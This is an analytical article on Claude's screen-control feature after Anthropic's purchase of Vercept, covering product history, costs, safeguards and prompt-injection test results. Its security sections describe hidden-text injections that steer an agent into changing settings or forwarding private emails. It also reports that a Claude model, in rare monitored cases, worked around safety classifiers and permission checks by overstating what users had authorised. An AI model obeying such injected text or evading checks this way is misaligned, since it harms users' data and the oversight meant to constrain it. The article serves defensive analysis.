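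In the first four weeks after the purchase, Vercept's engineers most likely worked on the program around Claude rather than on the model itself. Four weeks is far too short to train a large model, and Claude's OSWorld score had already reached 72.5% before the purchase. Developers had been able to use Claude to control a screen for 17 months, but office users still lacked a program on their own computer that could capture the screen, carry out Claude's clicks, ask for permission and stop on request. Vercept's Vy had been a program much like that, so its engineers had already dealt with many of the practical problems.

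Anthropic probably didn't just put Claude inside Vy. Vy already ran on Windows, yet Claude's screen control came to Windows eleven days after it came to the Mac. This is weak evidence, because extra testing could also explain the delay.

SiliconANGLE suggested instead that the feature probably relied on the open-source agent OpenClaw. It gave no evidence, and this is unlikely because Anthropic had its own tool for this.

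Ehsani wrote her post in the team's first month at Anthropic, so it can't show which later improvements she, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick worked on, or whether all three stayed.

### Why Claude uses the screen last

Vercept built Vy to do everything through the screen, which is Claude's last resort after connectors and the browser. Anthropic has been expanding the other two methods. At launch, browser control apparently worked only with Chrome, according to heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*. Cowork now has its own browser, which keeps Claude out of the user's tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*.

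The reasons for this order are speed, accuracy and cost. Suppose a user wants three messages from Slack. Claude can send one request through the connector and get back perhaps 2,000 tokens of text. If it uses the screen instead, it has to open Slack, search, scroll and read, which might take 15 screenshots, or 15,000 to 27,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 costs developers $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic, so the connector's reply would cost 1.6 cents and the screenshots 12 to 22 cents. Claude could also click the wrong thing at any of the 15 steps.

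Vercept argued that working from the screen lets an agent reach more software. If a small company uses Gmail, an online calendar, a supplier's website and a twenty-year-old accounts program, Claude needs two connectors, a browser and screen control to cover all four. An agent that works only from the screen needs one skill, and the user doesn't have to set up connectors. It also avoids the breakages that led Oren Etzioni to call APIs rickety.

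Reach is a reason to give an agent screen control, but not to use it for everything. If the Gmail connector works, an agent gains nothing by reading Gmail through the screen, even if it uses the accounts program that way. Relying on screen control made more sense for Vercept, which had about twenty employees and couldn't have built and maintained hundreds of connectors. Anthropic can, and many software makers will build connectors for it because they want their products to work with Claude.

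Some businesses do have large amounts of work that no connector can reach. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, Davide Locatelli, a research engineer at one of Anthropic's customers, describes agents that work inside healthcare and insurance systems with no API. After Anthropic's developer tool began allowing batches of actions, Locatelli's longest insurance claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13, the cost per task fell by about 30%, and the completion rate reached 100%, without any change to the instructions.

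Anthropic picked this customer to promote the tool, and Locatelli didn't say how many runs the 100% success rate covers, so it may rest on only a few. The time saving is easier to believe, since Claude no longer has to stop and think after every click. A 13-minute workflow is still slow compared with a connector, but these systems don't have one.

For websites, Anthropic has moved further from Vercept's approach. The same release added the browser tool that reads a page's structure, and Anthropic says agents hit the right element more reliably with it than with pixels alone. Agents that read pixels are then needed mainly for desktop programs and poorly structured pages. That is a smaller market than all computer work, which Vercept had set out to serve, but it includes some of the most tedious office jobs.

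### What Vy's users lost and gained

By late 2026 a former Vy user on a Claude plan for individuals had a more capable assistant in most respects.

| | Vy in early 2026 | Claude's screen control in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Mac and Windows | Mac and Windows |
| Ways into software | The screen | Connectors, then a browser, then the screen |
| Explaining a task | In words or by demonstration | In words |
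| During the task | User could watch, pause and take the mouse | User can stop it, and on newer Macs can keep working |
| Repeating a task | Saved runs and recorded demonstrations | Instructions such as "check my emails every morning" |

The main feature lost seems to be teaching by demonstration. In its guide to screen control, Anthropic mentions no way to record a task and have Claude repeat it. Some jobs are much easier to show than to describe. A person who prepares the same monthly report from three programs may know which menu to open and which box to untick without being able to name either. People writing instructions also tend to leave out steps they do without thinking, and Claude then has to guess.

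Vy's users gained phone access, connectors and the ability to keep using their computers while the agent worked. The company that made their new agent also controlled its planner, so another company's update could no longer suddenly make the agent better or worse.

Businesses that had used Vy found it harder to replace, because Anthropic doesn't offer screen control on its plans for companies, Team and Enterprise. Their staff could have bought individual subscriptions if their employer allowed it. A larger company could also have built its own agent with the developer tool, but a four-person finance team is unlikely to have a programmer to spare.

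### The product from July to December

In July, Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and phones so that a task could finish while the user's laptop was shut, Stan (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork comes to web and mobile*. From 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro and Max plans ran in Anthropic's cloud, according to Legouge (2026) in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*. Anthropic removed the option to run new tasks only on the user's computer, though users could continue tasks they had already started there.

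As Anthropic moved more of Cowork to its own servers, screen control, the part closest to Vercept's work, still depended on the user's computer. According to the guide Anthropic was using in mid-November, the computer had to be awake and the desktop app open. Claude can't click on a program that isn't running. With the laptop shut, it could presumably collect figures from email but not enter them in a desktop accounts program.

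The biggest improvement to screen control itself came on 3 September, when Anthropic let Claude work in the background. Previously, Claude took over the pointer and keyboard, and the user had to wait. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* that Claude now mostly leaves both alone. Claude generally waits while the user is typing, and it asks once per session before taking the full screen. Anthropic describes this only for Macs running macOS 15 or later.

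A slow agent is much more useful if it can work in the background. Vy's reviewers had complained about its speed, and Anthropic admits that Claude is slow on the screen too. If a task takes Claude 13 minutes and a person five, giving it to Claude saves the person time only if they can do something else while Claude works.

By mid-November, eight months after the launch, Anthropic called the subscriber feature a beta instead of a research preview and had extended it to its Ultra plan. It still warned, as it had in March, that complex tasks sometimes needed a second try. The Decoder had written at the launch that Claude had yet to prove reliable and secure enough for real work. It pointed out that OpenAI's browser-only agent hadn't been reliable enough to catch on.

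Anthropic had gone further with the developer version, making it generally available and allowing customers to use it for work covered by HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. A hospital's software supplier can therefore use Claude's screen control on patient records, while an ordinary business subscriber can't use it at all. This is probably because a developer can give Claude a separate virtual machine containing only one program. Anthropic acknowledges that on a subscriber's desktop there is no sandbox, or protective barrier, between Claude and the user's applications.

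How much people use screen control is harder to establish. *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in July what people were doing with Cowork. But even a complete count of Cowork tasks wouldn't show how many needed the screen, because Claude turns to it last. Claude may summarize a user's messages for the week, for example, without ever moving a pointer. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the share of tasks that reach the third step, screen control, and how often those tasks succeed.

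### Prompt injection and the reach of the mouse

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Claude's ability to "act just like you" on a computer made it more trustworthy. That ability makes Claude less trustworthy from a security standpoint.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a café's opening hours and add them to a calendar. The café's web page also contains, in small grey type, an instruction for any AI reading the page to change the computer's wallpaper. This instruction is a prompt injection because it comes from the page and not from the user. The injection succeeds if the assistant obeys it.

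The result depends on what the assistant can reach. A chatbot can only write about ducks. An agent with a calendar connector has no command for changing the wallpaper, so the worst it can do is add a strange appointment. An agent with a separate browser can visit a page of duck pictures but can't open the computer's settings. An agent that controls the screen can open the settings and change the wallpaper if the user has given it access to them.

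A real attacker might try to steal private data. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and will work on every agent that obeys it. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to this kind of attack, including one that uses only connectors. Screen control lets the agent do more once the attack has worked.

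Vy had the same weakness in principle, since it also worked with the user's own programs and accounts. Vercept's published grounding scores don't measure resistance to injection, and a model that finds buttons accurately can also find the one an attacker tells it to click.

### The safeguards

Claude asks the user's permission before it uses each application. Anthropic blocks some sensitive applications by default, including trading platforms and cryptocurrency apps, and users can block others. In the wallpaper example, Claude would have to ask for access to the settings, and an attentive user would wonder why a question about a café required it.

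This safeguard is weaker when an attack needs only the application the user has already approved. Someone who asks Claude to summarise their inbox through the screen has to let it use the email program, which can also send messages. Besides speed, another reason to prefer a connector is that its maker can let Claude read messages but not send them.

Applications also affect one another. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Some links take effect as soon as the page loads, such as an "unsubscribe" link that cancels a newsletter subscription.

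Anthropic also scans Claude's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a page, for signs of prompt injection. In many of its products, detectors called probes check the results of Claude's actions before Claude responds to them. In its default mode, Claude Code also has a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that an attack must therefore get past checks on both what Claude takes in and what it does.

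The second layer adds more protection if it misses different attacks from the first. If each layer misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but almost one in ten does if the attacks that get past the first layer nearly always get past the second. One layer checks for suspicious text and the other for dangerous actions, so their mistakes probably overlap only in part. The second layer would have difficulty catching an action that looks routine, such as sending an ordinary email to the wrong person.

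The user can also stop Claude at any point, but only a user who is watching will know when to do it. In March, a person at the computer could hardly avoid watching, because Claude took over the pointer. Since September, Claude has been able to work in windows behind the one in use, and a person who assigns a task through Dispatch may be away from the computer altogether. The changes that made screen control more convenient have therefore made the stop button less useful, so safety depends more on the automatic safeguards.

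Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring money or deleting files, but warns that this doesn't always work. Risks can also arise without an attacker. While monitoring Fable 5.1's use inside the company as part of its tests, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, but an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day for each of many users will run into rare events fairly often.

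### How often attacks succeed

Three weeks before the purchase, Anthropic published tests of how well Claude Opus 4.6 resisted prompt injection. On tasks that used the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

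If each attack on Claude's screen control had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was lower, so attacks must have nearly always failed in some test cases and succeeded quickly in others.

The percentages also suggest a small test, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. If the test had 14 cases, the safeguards protected three more of them, and the 57.1% has a margin of error of about 26 points. With 28 cases, the margin would be about 18 points. In either case, Anthropic's safeguards in February still often let a persistent attacker through.

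Later models did much better on other tests.

| Model | What the test covered | Attempts or cases | Safeguards against injection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Screen | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, tools and screen | 15 attempts | Off | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, tools and screen | 15 attempts | Off | 2.8% |
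| Opus 5 | Coding, tools and screen | 15 attempts | Off | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 cases | Probably on | 0% |

The mixed-test results for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, reported by The Decoder, come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security firm. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to trick AI models. For the benchmark, it chose 1,804 of the attacks that worked across several models and arranged them into 37 scenarios, in which a successful attack would leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. Anthropic says government AI institutes in Britain and the United States helped create the benchmark. Gray Swan tested Claude with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without its specific defences against injection, so Claude's products may be safer than the versions tested.

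The 57.1% for Opus 4.6 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 come from different tests, so the fall still doesn't measure progress on screen tasks. An attacker had 200 attempts in one test and 15 in the other. Gray Swan's attacks also come from a fixed list, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked. Most importantly, the 2.0% combines screen tasks with coding and tool use, and Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in one coding test while failing often on the screen. If a third of Gray Swan's cases involved the screen, and all the successful attacks were among them, the rate for screen tasks would be 6%.

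The perfect browser result is limited evidence too. With 129 independent cases, a model that failed 2.3% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. A browser is also a narrower environment than a whole desktop, and in a browser Claude can read a page's structure instead of relying on a screenshot.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence, because the test and conditions were the same for both. Successful attacks fell by almost two-thirds with Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic sells the model, but an outside firm's results support his remark.

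Even a low success rate matters when attacks are easy to repeat. If a malicious email fooled 2% of the agents that read it, sending it to a thousand inboxes would give the attacker about twenty victims. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic reports further progress since Opus 5. In September, Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Fable 5 in each of the four settings that Anthropic tests, including the screen, and was the most resistant Claude model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks later and described it as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic is more cautious in the model's system card, where it describes the results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 and adds that the model is more likely than earlier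 ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so none of these results describes its newest model.

In a separate test of what happens when the user is the attacker, Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting data about people without authorisation. With production safeguards off, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, refused 85.71%. So the model that best resists hidden instructions isn't necessarily the best at refusing harmful requests from its user.

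### The warning about sensitive data

When it launched the feature in March, Anthropic advised users to start with applications they trusted and not to work with sensitive data. The warning still stood in mid-November, when Anthropic also told users in its guide not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government applications. It strongly advised against using screen control to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process medical information or work in applications that contain other people's personal information.

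This is partly because Claude works from screenshots, so it sees whatever is visible in the applications it is allowed to use, whether or not the task requires it. A user who asks for help with a chart may also show Claude the salary column beside it. Anthropic therefore recommends closing sensitive files before starting a task, which is sensible but easy to forget, especially for someone assigning the task from a phone.

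This advice, if followed strictly, would rule out using Claude's screen control with most email programs and customer lists, since nearly all of them contain other people's personal information. It would also rule out some work people did with Vy, such as matching invoices, because Anthropic doesn't recommend screen control for applications that hold sensitive financial data.
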